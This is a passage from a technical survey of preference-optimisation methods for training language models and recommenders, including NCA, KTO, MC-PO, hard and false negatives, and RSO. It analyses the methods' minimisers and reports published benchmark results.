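With two candidates, NCA stays much closer to the reference policy than intended because each response contributes to the estimate of $Z$ that scales its own label. In sets that contain C, the estimate averages $(4 + 1.6)/2 = 2.8$, above the true 1.6, so C's label is too small. In sets that contain A, it averages 1.3, so A's label is too large. A label also can't exceed 1, so $e^{\hat r}$ can't exceed $K$. With two candidates and $\beta = 1$, no response can more than double its reference probability, but C's would need to grow by a factor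 of 2.5.

C's probabilities match the self-normalised estimates in the opening section. NCA's policy is the average self-normalised estimate of $\pi^*$ from $K$ draws, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,K\,\bar w(y)$ is the total label that $y$ receives per set, on average.

This identity requires responses sampled from the reference policy. With uniform responses and unlimited $K$, $e^{\hat r}$ should be 0.5, 1, 2 and 0.5. These values are in the right proportions, but multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives a total of 0.8. A language model's probabilities must sum to one, so training cannot reach these values exactly. Minimising the loss under that constraint gives probabilities of about 0.34, 0.38, 0.22 and 0.05. A is then 6.5 times as likely as D, although their rewards are equal and the reference ratio is 5.

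For pairs, NCA resembles IPO. Under Bradley-Terry with $\alpha = 1$, a response's soft label in a pair is its probability of beating the other response, so $K\bar w(y)$ is twice its average win rate against opponents drawn from the sampler. The implicit reward of a response that always wins settles at $\log 2$. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) give the same value for pairwise NCA in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*

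### The 2024 experiments on falling likelihood

Chen and colleagues tested both losses on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, scored by GPT-4. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and evaluated it on MT-bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of ten. InfoNCA scored 7.63 and NCA 7.52. DPO scored 7.34 when trained on one pair per prompt and 7.38 when trained on all six.

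Using four responses instead of two raised InfoNCA's MT-bench score from 73.8 to 76.3 (out of 100 here) and NCA's from 73.2 to 75.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger $K$ gives a better estimate of $Z$. That could explain NCA's gain, but InfoNCA gained slightly more even though its minimiser doesn't depend on the estimate. The extra responses probably help both losses by adding training data. Because UltraFeedback's responses come from various models, using more of them would not make NCA exact.

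The main argument for NCA came from UltraInteract, a dataset of pairs for complex reasoning. During DPO training the preferred responses became less probable, while under NCA they became more probable. On eight reasoning, coding and mathematics tests, the average scores were:

| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral, 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

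Chen and colleagues hypothesise that NCA does better because it keeps the likelihood of the preferred response from falling, which matters most when that response is the correct answer. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, since the two losses also differ in how far they move the policy. These results are from early 2024, and the models are weak by current standards.

### Reasoning and speech in 2026

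*Surgical Post-Training* (2026) still raises the concern about falling likelihood, reporting that late in DPO training the preferred responses' reward stops growing while the dispreferred responses' reward drops sharply. It argues that ranking is the wrong goal for reasoning, where an answer is either correct or incorrect.

*Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses NCA as the training loss on 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. It reports average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks.

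| Model | Untrained | NCA, all pairs | NCA, random subset | NCA, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 35.5 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.1 | 46.0 | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 55.1 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 69.8 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 71.8 |

NCA on all pairs adds between 0.5 and 1.6 points. In the 2024 experiment it added 11.2 points to the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model but only 1.6 to the stronger Mixtral. Across five seeds on the smallest model, NCA's average had a standard deviation of 0.6. On that model SimPO did slightly better, at 36.6, and KTO scored 35.6. The comparison does not include DPO, so it can't confirm NCA's earlier advantage. The choice of loss made less difference than the selection method in the last column, which repeatedly scores the pairs with the current model and trains on those it gets most confidently wrong.

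*ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) returns to InfoNCA's softmax, with hard labels and fresh samples. It draws eight solutions per problem from the latest policy and compares each of the highest-scoring ones with all the lower-scoring ones. The loss never compares correct solutions with each other, so it does not directly change their relative probabilities. With hard labels, the optimal gap between correct and incorrect solutions is infinite, and a KL penalty keeps each update small. Starting from Qwen3-4B, the method averaged 63.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 57.8% for DPO on regularly refreshed samples and 61.8% for DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. The standard deviations over four repeated evaluations were 6.6 to 9.6 points, so the 1.2-point lead over DAPO is weak evidence that *ReNCE* performs better.

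Vu and colleagues compared DPO and NCA directly on CosyVoice, a text-to-speech model. They used expert speech as the positive and the model's own speech as the assumed negative. The table gives the share of words in the output that a speech recogniser got wrong, and the change in the expert speech's log probability per token. Before this training, the model's error rate was 3.87%.

| Expert speech | Loss | β | Word error rate | Change in log probability |
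|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | DPO | 0.1 | 4.59% | −0.348 |
| Human recordings | DPO | 0.01 | 29.78% | −3.473 |
| Human recordings | NCA | 0.1 | 3.76% | +0.033 |
| Human recordings | NCA | 0.01 | 3.67% | +0.061 |
| Synthetic speech | DPO | 0.1 | 3.27% | −0.318 |
| Synthetic speech | NCA | 0.1 | 3.62% | +0.038 |

The results with human recordings fit the 2024 explanation. NCA raised the recordings' likelihood and slightly improved the output, while DPO lowered that likelihood and damaged the output, severely at $\beta = 0.01$. With assumed negatives, DPO's minimiser raises the data ratio to the power $1/\beta$, which is 100 at that setting.

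With synthetic speech, however, DPO lowered the expert likelihood by almost as much and still produced the clearer output. A falling likelihood therefore does not by itself show that training has gone wrong, because the model can move probability from the expert sequences to others that are just as good or better.

### KTO's reference point

NCA still needs several scored responses to each prompt. KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, needs only one response and a label of desirable or undesirable. Following Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, KTO compares a response's implicit reward with a reference level:

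$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta z_0 - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable,}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \beta z_0\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable,}\end{cases} \qquad z_0 = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for having more labels of one kind than the other.

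The KL divergence is a natural reference level because $\beta z_0$ is the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses to the prompt. Subtracting this average from a response's implicit reward measures how much better the response is than what the policy usually writes. It also cancels any constant that shifts all the implicit rewards for a prompt, including $\beta \log Z(x)$. DPO cancels these constants by subtracting the implicit reward of a second response to the same prompt, whereas KTO uses an average over all responses.

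Computing that average would require sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead shift the responses in a small batch by one place, so that each prompt is matched with another prompt's response. With $m$ examples, where $j$ is the next example after $i$ and the last wraps round to the first, the estimate is

$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i)}\Big).$$

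KTO might match a question about taxes with a pasta recipe. It doesn't use the original pairs because people often chose those responses as especially good or bad examples, so their log ratios are unusually large.

In-batch negatives in recommenders also come from other examples, but KTO does not use the recipe as a negative. KTO sends no gradient through $\hat z_0$, so the recipe only helps set the reference level.

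The biases also differ. A popular video is a plausible choice for any user, and the logQ correction accounts for how often it appears. A policy would almost never answer a tax question with a recipe, so the recipe's importance weight for estimating the KL divergence is practically zero. Reweighting a few mismatched responses therefore cannot recover an average over the answers the policy would give. All prompts in the batch also share one estimate, although the true divergence varies by prompt.

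Ethayarajh and colleagues call the estimate "biased but convenient" and say that replacing negative values with zero adds upward bias but reduces variance. They also warn that the result may still be too low, because the policy can learn to make undesirable responses less probable after any prompt. They defend the estimate by arguing that people don't know the full distribution of possible responses either, and judge against whatever they have seen recently. If the reference policy has already been fine-tuned on the desirable responses, they say the estimate quickly approaches zero and can be set to zero.

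An error in $\hat z_0$ does not change the direction in which KTO pushes a response. Suppose a response appears $n_+$ times as desirable and $n_-$ times as undesirable, and write $a = \hat r_\theta - \beta \hat z_0$. Since $\sigma(-a) = 1 - \sigma(a)$, its terms add up to

$$\lambda_D n_+ - (\lambda_D n_+ - \lambda_U n_-)\,\sigma(a).$$

The loss keeps falling as $a$ rises if $\lambda_D n_+$ is larger than $\lambda_U n_-$, and as $a$ drops if it is smaller. In either case the loss has no finite optimum, so minimizing it doesn't recover the graded probabilities of $\pi^*$.

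When the labels come from comparisons, the sampling of opponents can still change whether KTO raises or lowers a response. Ethayarajh and colleagues convert preference data by marking each winner desirable and each loser undesirable. With equal weights, KTO then raises a response only if it wins more than half its comparisons. In the four-response example, B beats A two times out of three and loses to C two times out of three. If B faces C in 60% of its comparisons and A in the rest, it wins 47% of them and KTO lowers it. If the shares are reversed, B wins 53% and KTO raises it.

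The estimate $\hat z_0$ does affect the size of each step, which is largest when the implicit reward is near the reference level. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the true divergence is 20 (within the range that Feng and colleagues measured) and the estimate is zero. A response whose log ratio is also 20 should get the largest possible step, but it gets one only 42% as large. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the step shrinks to zero as the implicit reward moves far from the reference level. They see this as protection against mislabelled examples, but note that it can also prevent the model from learning from hard examples that are necessary.

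In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, removing KTO's reference point lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 49.5%. Both results were well above DPO's 40.0%. So even a biased reference point helped, but most of KTO's advantage over DPO in that test did not depend on it.

In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapt KTO to models that refine a whole text in parallel and can only estimate its log probability. Their reference level is the average score of the batch's own labelled examples, which Ethayarajh and colleagues avoided using. Computing it takes no extra model passes. They prove that, among reference levels shared by the whole batch, this one minimises the variance that noisy probability estimates add to the centred scores.

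They also bound the bias in the loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, weights of 1 and centred scores with a standard deviation of 4, the bias is at most 0.1, for a loss between 0 and 1. This bias is relative to a loss that uses the noise-free batch average, so the bound doesn't cover the difference between that average and the KL divergence. The trained model won 65.9% of comparisons against the original LLaDA-8B-Instruct on one dataset and 62.3% on another, with a language model as the judge.

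## MC-PO: drawing hard negatives from the model being trained

Most of the methods so far draw negatives without looking at their scores. MC-PO (Monte Carlo preference optimization) instead uses the current model to choose among several candidates, which favours hard negatives, the ones the model scores highly. Chen and colleagues at Amazon, whose reading of DPO as a sampled softmax appears in the opening section, derive the method from maximum likelihood. They treat the preferred responses as samples from $\pi^*$ and fit the model

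$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)}}{Z_\theta(x)}, \qquad Z_\theta(x) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)}.$$

This $p_\theta$ is the proposal distribution reweighted by the implicit reward, and is different from the policy $\pi_\theta$. We estimate the normalising sum of $p_\theta$ using the dispreferred responses.

### Contrastive divergence and the sampling kernel

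As with any full softmax, the gradient for a preferred response $y_0$ is

$$-\nabla \hat r_\theta(x,y_0) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[\nabla \hat r_\theta(x,y)].$$

The second term needs samples from $p_\theta$. One way to get them is to run a Markov chain, a random procedure that moves from one response to the next. If its rule for moving (its *kernel*) leaves $p_\theta$ unchanged, a long enough chain eventually produces samples from $p_\theta$ wherever it started. *Contrastive divergence*, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, saves time by starting the chain at a real data point and taking only a few steps, often just one. Once the model resembles the data, that starting point is close to a sample from the model.

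Omer and Michaeli (2020), in *Contrastive Divergence Learning is a Time Reversal Adversarial Game*, explain that Hinton's derivation of contrastive divergence drops a term because it is hard to compute and supposedly small. Without that term, the updates are generally not the gradient of any fixed loss, so we can't assume that training minimises a loss and have to ask where it converges.

MC-PO takes one step with this kernel:

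1. Start from the preferred response $y_0$ and draw $L$ candidates $y_1, \dots, y_L$ from $q$.
2. Give each of the $L+1$ responses, including $y_0$, the weight $w_i = e^{\hat r_\theta(y_i)} / \sum_j e^{\hat r_\theta(y_j)}$.
3. Draw one response at random according to these weights and use it as the negative.

In the four-response example with $\beta = 1$ and a policy equal to $\pi^*$, $e^{\hat r}$ is 0.625, 1.25, 2.5 and 0.625 for A, B, C and D. If B is the preferred response and the candidates are A, A and C, the weights of B and the candidates add up to 5. The kernel returns C half the time, A a quarter of the time and B itself a quarter of the time.

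In practice the candidates come from a stored dataset, so the model only has to score them. Chen and colleagues report that training takes about 30% longer than with DPO.

MC-PO's kernel comes from *On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence* (Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2024). The paper proves that averaging over the draw in step 3 gives exactly the gradient of the ranking version of noise-contrastive estimation, which is the softmax over $y_0$ and all $L$ candidates. One-step contrastive divergence is therefore the same sampled softmax with an extra random draw. The draw adds noise, but it means training needs a gradient for only one candidate instead of all of them. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect MC-PO to beat a softmax over the full candidate set.

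### When the fitted model gives the intended policy

Maximum likelihood makes $p_\theta$ equal to $\pi^*$, but the model we deploy is $\pi_\theta$. Setting $p_\theta = \pi^*$ and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi_\theta \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi^*}{q}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

the usual minimiser with assumed negatives. It equals $\pi^*$ only if $q \propto (\pi^*)^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ the right proposal is the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value in Chen and colleagues' experiments, it is almost $\pi^*$ itself, which nobody can sample from.

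In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Chen and colleagues suggest using the reference policy as the proposal because it covers every response that $\pi^*$ can produce. Coverage isn't enough when $\beta$ differs from 1, because the penalty that defines $\pi^*$ and the one in the loss multiply, as they do with other assumed negatives. For example, a nominal penalty of 0.01 becomes an effective penalty of 0.0001.

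The experiments depart from the theory in other ways too. Some candidates come from a mixture of models including GPT-4 and Llama 2, so $q$ isn't the reference policy. The preferred response is the top-ranked one in its set, not a sample from $\pi^*$.

### Counting the same score twice

Once the kernel has returned a negative $y_z$, the contrastive divergence update raises $\hat r_\theta(y_0)$ and lowers $\hat r_\theta(y_z)$ by equal amounts. It needs no further weighting because the kernel already favours high-scoring negatives. MC-PO with one negative instead puts $y_z$ into the DPO loss, which multiplies the same update by $\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_z) - \hat r_\theta(y_0)\big)$. This factor grows with the negative's score, so the score affects both how often a negative is drawn and how far each draw pushes it down. In the example, the kernel draws C twice as often as A, and the DPO factor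 is 0.67 for C and 0.33 for A, so C receives four times A's total downward push. Chen and colleagues present the larger gradient as an advantage of hard negatives. It may help in practice, but it doesn't follow from estimating the normalising sum.

Omer and Michaeli derive the correct weight using a classifier that takes a data point and a negative drawn by a Markov chain, and predicts which came first. If the chain is reversible and leaves $p_\theta$ unchanged, both orders are equally likely under the model, so the weight on every pair is one half. The kernel above is reversible, so its weight should be constant. In recommender terms, DPO omits the logQ correction for the second draw. The kernel multiplies each candidate's sampling probability by $e^{\hat r}$, and subtracting the log of that factor would cancel the candidate's score.

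The double weighting also changes where training comes to rest. Write $e_i$ for $e^{\hat r_\theta(y_i)}$ and let positives come from a distribution $p$.

1. Given a list of $L+1$ responses, the chance that $a$ is the positive is proportional to $p(a)/q(a)$, by the classification argument from the YouTube section.
2. If $a$ is the positive, the kernel draws $b$ with probability $e_b/\sum_j e_j$, and DPO then weights the pair by $e_b/(e_a+e_b)$.
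3. The pushes in the two directions balance when
$$\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\,e_b^2 = \frac{p(b)}{q(b)}\,e_a^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e^{\hat r_\theta(y)} \propto \sqrt{\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}.$$

A single weighting would give $p/q$ without the square root. The double weighting halves every gap in implicit reward, and the policy becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(p/q)^{1/(2\beta)}$, as if $\beta$ were twice as large. With $\beta = 1$ and reference candidates, C ends at 0.163 instead of 0.25.

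This result holds for any number of candidates if the kernel can return the positive. When it does, the pair contributes no gradient. If an implementation excludes the positive from the draw, one candidate gives ordinary DPO, and the square root appears as candidates are added. The factor of two is fairly harmless, since developers choose $\beta$ by trial and error anyway and it doesn't change how the responses rank by implicit reward.

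### What the unbiasedness result assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove that the estimated gradient of $\log Z_\theta$ is unbiased, and they use this to explain why online training works better than offline training. The proof assumes that the preferred response comes from $p_\theta$, the model being fitted, and that the other responses come independently from $q$.

But if every preferred response came from $p_\theta$, the first term of the likelihood gradient would average $-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\nabla \hat r_\theta]$ and cancel the second, so the expected gradient would be zero. The condition holds exactly when the model already matches the data. Olmin and colleagues, who first proved the result in this setting, acknowledge that real training doesn't strictly meet the condition. They conclude only that the bias shrinks as the model approaches the data, whereas the bias of plain importance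 sampling does not.

The online version, OnMC-PO, samples several responses from the current policy and takes the best as the preferred response. That misses the assumption in two ways:

- The best of several samples is not an ordinary sample. If we draw six responses from the reference policy in the running example and always keep the best, C is the preferred response 47% of the time. It makes up 10% of the samples and has a probability of 25% under $\pi^*$.
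- The policy $\pi_\theta$ is not $p_\theta$. With reference candidates and $\beta = 0.01$, $p_\theta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{0.99}\,\pi_\theta^{0.01}$, which is usually much closer to the reference than to the current policy.

The 2026 version adds a second result, that the estimate is unbiased when the proposal $q$ equals $p_\theta$. Since $p_\theta$ is defined as $q\,e^{\hat r}$ divided by its sum over responses, they are equal only if every response has the same implicit reward, as is the case at the start of training.

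Gutmann and Hyvärinen had recommended noise that resembles the data. Olmin and colleagues offer a better argument for hard negatives. Their link to contrastive divergence suggests using noise that resembles the current model, because the negatives are used to estimate an average under that model. However, their loss divides by the probability of each noise sample, which corrects for the choice of noise.

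### Benchmark results

Chen and colleagues trained three models. They trained two supervised fine-tuned models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from various models. The top-ranked response was the preferred one, and five of the others were candidates for the negative. The third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated six responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama picked the best.

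The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended instructions, with Mistral Large as the judge. The standard deviations are over three seeds.

| Method | Mistral: Alpaca | Mistral: Arena | Llama: Alpaca | Llama: Arena | Llama Instruct: Alpaca | Llama Instruct: Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random negative | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 42.0 ± 11.9 | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 75.9 ± 0.8 |
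| SimPO | 18.6 ± 2.6 | 48.3 ± 3.9 | 33.7 ± 1.4 | 60.7 ± 1.0 | 54.3 ± 1.5 | 73.4 ± 1.4 |
| CPO | 24.3 ± 0.4 | 49.7 ± 0.3 | 29.1 ± 1.0 | 55.3 ± 0.6 | 65.3 ± 0.5 | 77.9 ± 1.8 |
| KTO | 23.0 ± 0.2 | 45.8 ± 1.9 | 24.5 ± 1.4 | 53.4 ± 0.8 | 60.4 ± 0.7 | 71.2 ± 0.5 |
| NCA | 17.3 ± 0.4 | 39.9 ± 0.8 | 20.5 ± 0.4 | 53.4 ± 1.3 | 58.0 ± 0.4 | 72.4 ± 0.2 |
| MC-PO | 30.9 ± 0.9 | 52.8 ± 2.0 | 35.8 ± 0.3 | 63.8 ± 0.8 | 66.9 ± 0.7 | 76.7 ± 0.2 |
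| OnMC-PO | 30.5 ± 0.2 | 52.9 ± 0.5 | 39.7 ± 0.3 | 64.2 ± 0.6 | 72.6 ± 0.2 | 77.7 ± 0.9 |

CPO is a relative of SimPO that adds a term for imitating the preferred response. MC-PO beat all ten offline baselines in five of the six columns, and CPO scored highest in the other. The comparison with DPO is the most informative, because when MC-PO uses a single negative, the two methods differ only in how they choose it. On Mistral, DPO's results varied so much between seeds that MC-PO's lead was smaller than one standard deviation, so MC-PO's greater consistency is more convincing than its higher average. Chen and colleagues attribute MC-PO's small lead on the Instruct model to candidates that all came from one model and resembled each other.

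The evidence is firmer with more negatives per prompt. On the fine-tuned Llama model:

| Negatives used | Random: Alpaca | MC-PO: Alpaca | Random: Arena | MC-PO: Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7 | 35.8 | 60.3 | 63.8 |
| 2 | 33.7 | 36.7 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 34.4 | 37.4 | 61.2 | 66.2 |

With two or three negatives, the standard deviations are all below 0.7. DPO training that paired each preferred response separately with every candidate took four times as long and scored only 34.2 and 59.6. Chen and colleagues did not test a softmax over all five candidates, the comparison their theory requires.

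Two variants of MC-PO replace the kernel's random draw with a fixed rule. Max, which always takes the highest-weighted candidate, did as well as MC-PO when all five candidates were available. Min, which always takes the lowest-weighted one, gave worse and more variable results. Removing the better-ranked candidates from the dataset hurt both MC-PO and Max.

At $\beta = 0.01$, though, the kernel only weakly favors candidates with higher log ratios to the reference. A candidate whose log ratio is 20 higher than another's gets only 22% more weight, and one whose log ratio is 100 higher is only 2.7 times as likely to be drawn. At the start of training, all the weights are equal. MC-PO must therefore often have drawn negatives almost at random, so it is somewhat surprising that it did better than random negatives.

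A hard negative can also be too similar to the preferred response. Chen and colleagues swapped two tokens in a copy of each preferred response and added the copy to the candidates. Always using that copy as the negative produced a model with win rates of only 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.2% on Arena-Hard. Random selection gave 23.6% and 50.5%, and MC-PO gave 29.0% and 58.1%. MC-PO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was still about seven points lower than without the altered copies.

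For the online version, OnMC-PO, Chen and colleagues split training into three parts and generated new responses with the current model before each part. This raised the Instruct model's AlpacaEval score from 66.9% to 72.6%. Online DPO with random negatives also reached 72.6%, so on that benchmark the gain came from the fresh responses, and the kernel made no visible difference. On Arena-Hard, OnMC-PO scored 77.7% and online DPO scored 73.3%. The 2026 version of the paper leaves out the online method.

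*HPS* (2025) has the same goal. It builds a distribution over the dispreferred responses that penalises harder ones more. A parameter $\gamma$ sets how heavily the distribution weights the harder responses, and importance sampling reduces the number of responses needed in training.

### Hard negatives that users would have liked

In both of MC-PO's datasets, a judge had ranked the preferred response above every candidate. Recommenders have no such ranking, and a negative that the model scores highly is more likely to be a false negative, an item the user would like. Suppose a user would like 20 of the 10,000 items they haven't seen, and a decent model puts 10 of these in its top 50. A negative drawn at random would be false 0.2% of the time, compared with 20% for one drawn from the top 50.

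Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE*, propose a compromise called RoDPO. It collects the model's $K$ highest-scoring items, leaves out the one the user actually chose, and draws the negative uniformly from the rest. The negative is still hard, but training no longer penalises the same item again and again. They compared samplers on Amazon's Toys and Games data, with 11,924 items:

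| Training | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 0.0495 |
| DPO, random negative | 0.0491 |
| DPO, highest-scoring negative | 0.0497 |
| DPO, random draw from the top 50 | 0.0521 |

Only the draw from the top 50 made a clear difference. A pool of 50 worked better than pools of 10, 20 or 100. Huang and colleagues attribute the poor result from using the highest-scoring negative to false negatives, but did not measure how many there were. The loss includes a cross-entropy term over all the items, which already pushes each one down in proportion to its probability. The DPO term adds a second push near the top of the list, which could improve a top-five metric whether or not false negatives matter.

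The argument in the YouTube section was that false negatives don't harm a corrected softmax, because the proposal probability accounts for how often an item appears as a negative. This argument doesn't cover RoDPO, because its pool depends on the user and the current scores, and its loss doesn't correct for that dependence.

*Improving LLM-based Recommendation with Self-Hard Negatives from Intermediate Layers* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to reduce the harm from false negatives. Its negatives are tokens to which the intermediate layers of a language model give high probability. A small conventional recommender reduces the penalty on tokens that lead to items it predicts the user would like. On a dataset of musical instruments, removing this safeguard lowered the share of test cases with the right item in the top ten from 10.91% to 10.78%. Taking the negatives from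 the final layer instead lowered it to 10.59%, so the source of the negatives mattered more on this dataset than the protection against false ones.

### Subtracting the false negatives

Another approach keeps random negatives and removes the false ones statistically. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct and Weight*, borrow it from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains classifiers on known positives and a mixture of unknown cases. For a given user, let $\tau^+$ be the share of unlabelled items the user would like and $\tau^- = 1 - \tau^+$. The distribution of unlabelled items is then a mixture of liked and disliked ones,

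$$q = \tau^+ p^+ + \tau^- p^-.$$

Nobody can sample from $p^-$, the distribution of true negatives. But we can sample from $q$, and the user's known choices approximate $p^+$. Solving for $p^-$ gives, for any function $g$ of an item,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^-}[g] = \frac{1}{\tau^-}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q}[g] - \tau^+\,\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[g]\Big).$$

In the softmax loss, $g$ is the exponential of the item's score minus the positive's score, divided by a temperature. If $g$ averages 0.5 over random items and 0.9 over the user's other known positives, and $\tau^+ = 0.1$, the corrected average is $(0.5 - 0.09)/0.9 = 0.456$. With small samples, the numerator can be negative, which makes the logarithm in the loss undefined.

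What does the correction change at the minimiser? By the classification argument, the uncorrected loss gives $e^{s} \propto p^+/q$, where $s$ is the score divided by the temperature. The corrected loss gives

$$e^{s} \propto \frac{p^+}{p^-} = \frac{\tau^-\,\rho}{1 - \tau^+\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{p^+}{q}.$$

The corrected value always increases with $\rho$, so for a flexible model with an accurate $\tau^+$, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged and only widens the gaps near the top. With $\tau^+ = 0.1$, items with $\rho$ of 5 and 2.5 get corrected values of 9 and 3, so the ratio between them rises from 2 to 3. The correction can therefore improve the ranking only for models that can't fit every score.

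Yin and colleagues combine the correction with a weight of $e^{b(s_+ - s_-)}$, where $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the raw scores of the positive and the negative and $b$ is a tuning parameter. Unlike MC-PO, this weight favours easy negatives, because they argue that a low-scoring item is more likely to be a true negative. They also write that a larger $b$ emphasises hard negatives, which contradicts the formula. The table gives NDCG in the top 20 for LightGCN, a recommender that passes information along the links between users and items.

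| Loss | Health | Electronics | Gowalla | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.1235 | 0.0526 | 0.1628 | 0.1220 |
| Pairwise softmax | 0.1270 | 0.0536 | 0.1648 | 0.1233 |
| Correction only | 0.1243 | 0.0529 | 0.1632 | 0.1225 |
| Weighting only | 0.1279 | 0.0553 | 0.1657 | 0.1261 |
| Both | 0.1454 | 0.0633 | 0.1783 | 0.1306 |

The correction alone improves on the softmax by less than 1% and scores below the pairwise softmax on every dataset, as expected if it barely changes the ranking. The two parts together gain 7% to 20%, far more than the sum of their separate gains, and Yin and colleagues don't explain why. The full loss beats the best competing loss by 1% to 7.5% across three types of recommender.

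Results changed little for $\tau^+$ between 0.05 and 0.12. Taken literally, a value of 0.1 would mean that each user likes more than 11,000 of the 115,172 books, so $\tau^+$ seems to control the strength of the correction more than it estimates how many items users like.

### Why a labelled comparison avoids the problem

Huang and colleagues contrast recommenders with language models, whose negatives they say are strictly incorrect. That claim is too strong, because SPIN's negatives are responses that nobody compared with the demonstration, and some may be better than it. The relevant difference is between pairs that somebody judged and pairs that nobody did.

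Suppose two responses are equally good and the model scores both highly. If one is the recorded positive and the other is assumed to be negative, the recorded positive wins every time the sampler draws the other. Harder sampling draws that response more often, so it causes more wrong updates. In labelled comparisons, each response wins half the time, so the updates cancel when the gap between their scores is zero, however often the sampler draws the pair.

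MC-PO falls between these cases. Its negatives were ranked below the preferred response, but the ranking happens only once, before the kernel selects among them. If the judge put two close responses in the wrong order, the kernel can draw that pair repeatedly, and the pair is never judged again. Chen and colleagues drop Nectar's second-ranked response to reduce this noise, which often removes the hardest negative too. Choosing both responses by score and judging them afterwards would avoid the problem, but each new pair would need a new label.

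## RSO and WPO: importance weights on whole responses

Stored preference data usually come from other models or from an early version of the model being trained. New comparisons cost money, so two methods try to make cheap data resemble samples from a better distribution. RSO draws many responses from the reference policy and keeps a subset that resembles samples from the optimal policy that training aims for. WPO keeps the stored pairs and gives more weight to pairs the current policy is likely to write. Both apply importance sampling to whole responses, and exact weights quickly become unusable as responses get longer.

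### RSO: rejection sampling towards the optimum

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a reward model on human comparisons. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the log-odds that response $y$ beats a fixed baseline response.
2. Draw 64 candidates per prompt from the reference policy.
3. Accept each candidate with probability $e^{(r(x,y) - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. Continue until eight have passed.
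4. Pair the eight responses, let the reward model pick the winners, and train on the pairs with DPO's loss.

In the four-response example with $\beta = 1$, the acceptance probabilities for A, B, C and D are 1/4, 1/2, 1 and 1/4. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.125, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.025. Dividing these products by their total, 0.4, gives exactly $\pi^*$ without computing $Z$. The match is exact only with unlimited candidates. Keeping eight of 64, for example, can raise a response's share at most eightfold.

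The table gives win rates against the human-written or human-preferred target responses, with the language model PaLM 2-L as the judge. All runs use DPO's loss.

| Source of the pairs | Summaries, 770M model | Dialogue, 770M model | Summaries, 11B model | Dialogue, 11B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored human comparisons | 67.7% | 24.0% | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Reference samples, labelled by the reward model | 69.0% | 39.6% | 85.7% | 66.8% |
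| RSO | 71.9% | 41.0% | 86.0% | 70.3% |

The middle row separates the effect of new labelled samples from the effect of rejection sampling. In dialogue, the new samples account for most of the gain. But when human raters compared the small model's summaries, they chose the one from RSO training 48% of the time, the one from training on stored comparisons 21%, and the one from training on ordinary reference samples 10%, so the rejection step accounts for the whole improvement there. These are 2023 results on T5 models, which are weak by current standards.

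### Does the likelihood argument hold?

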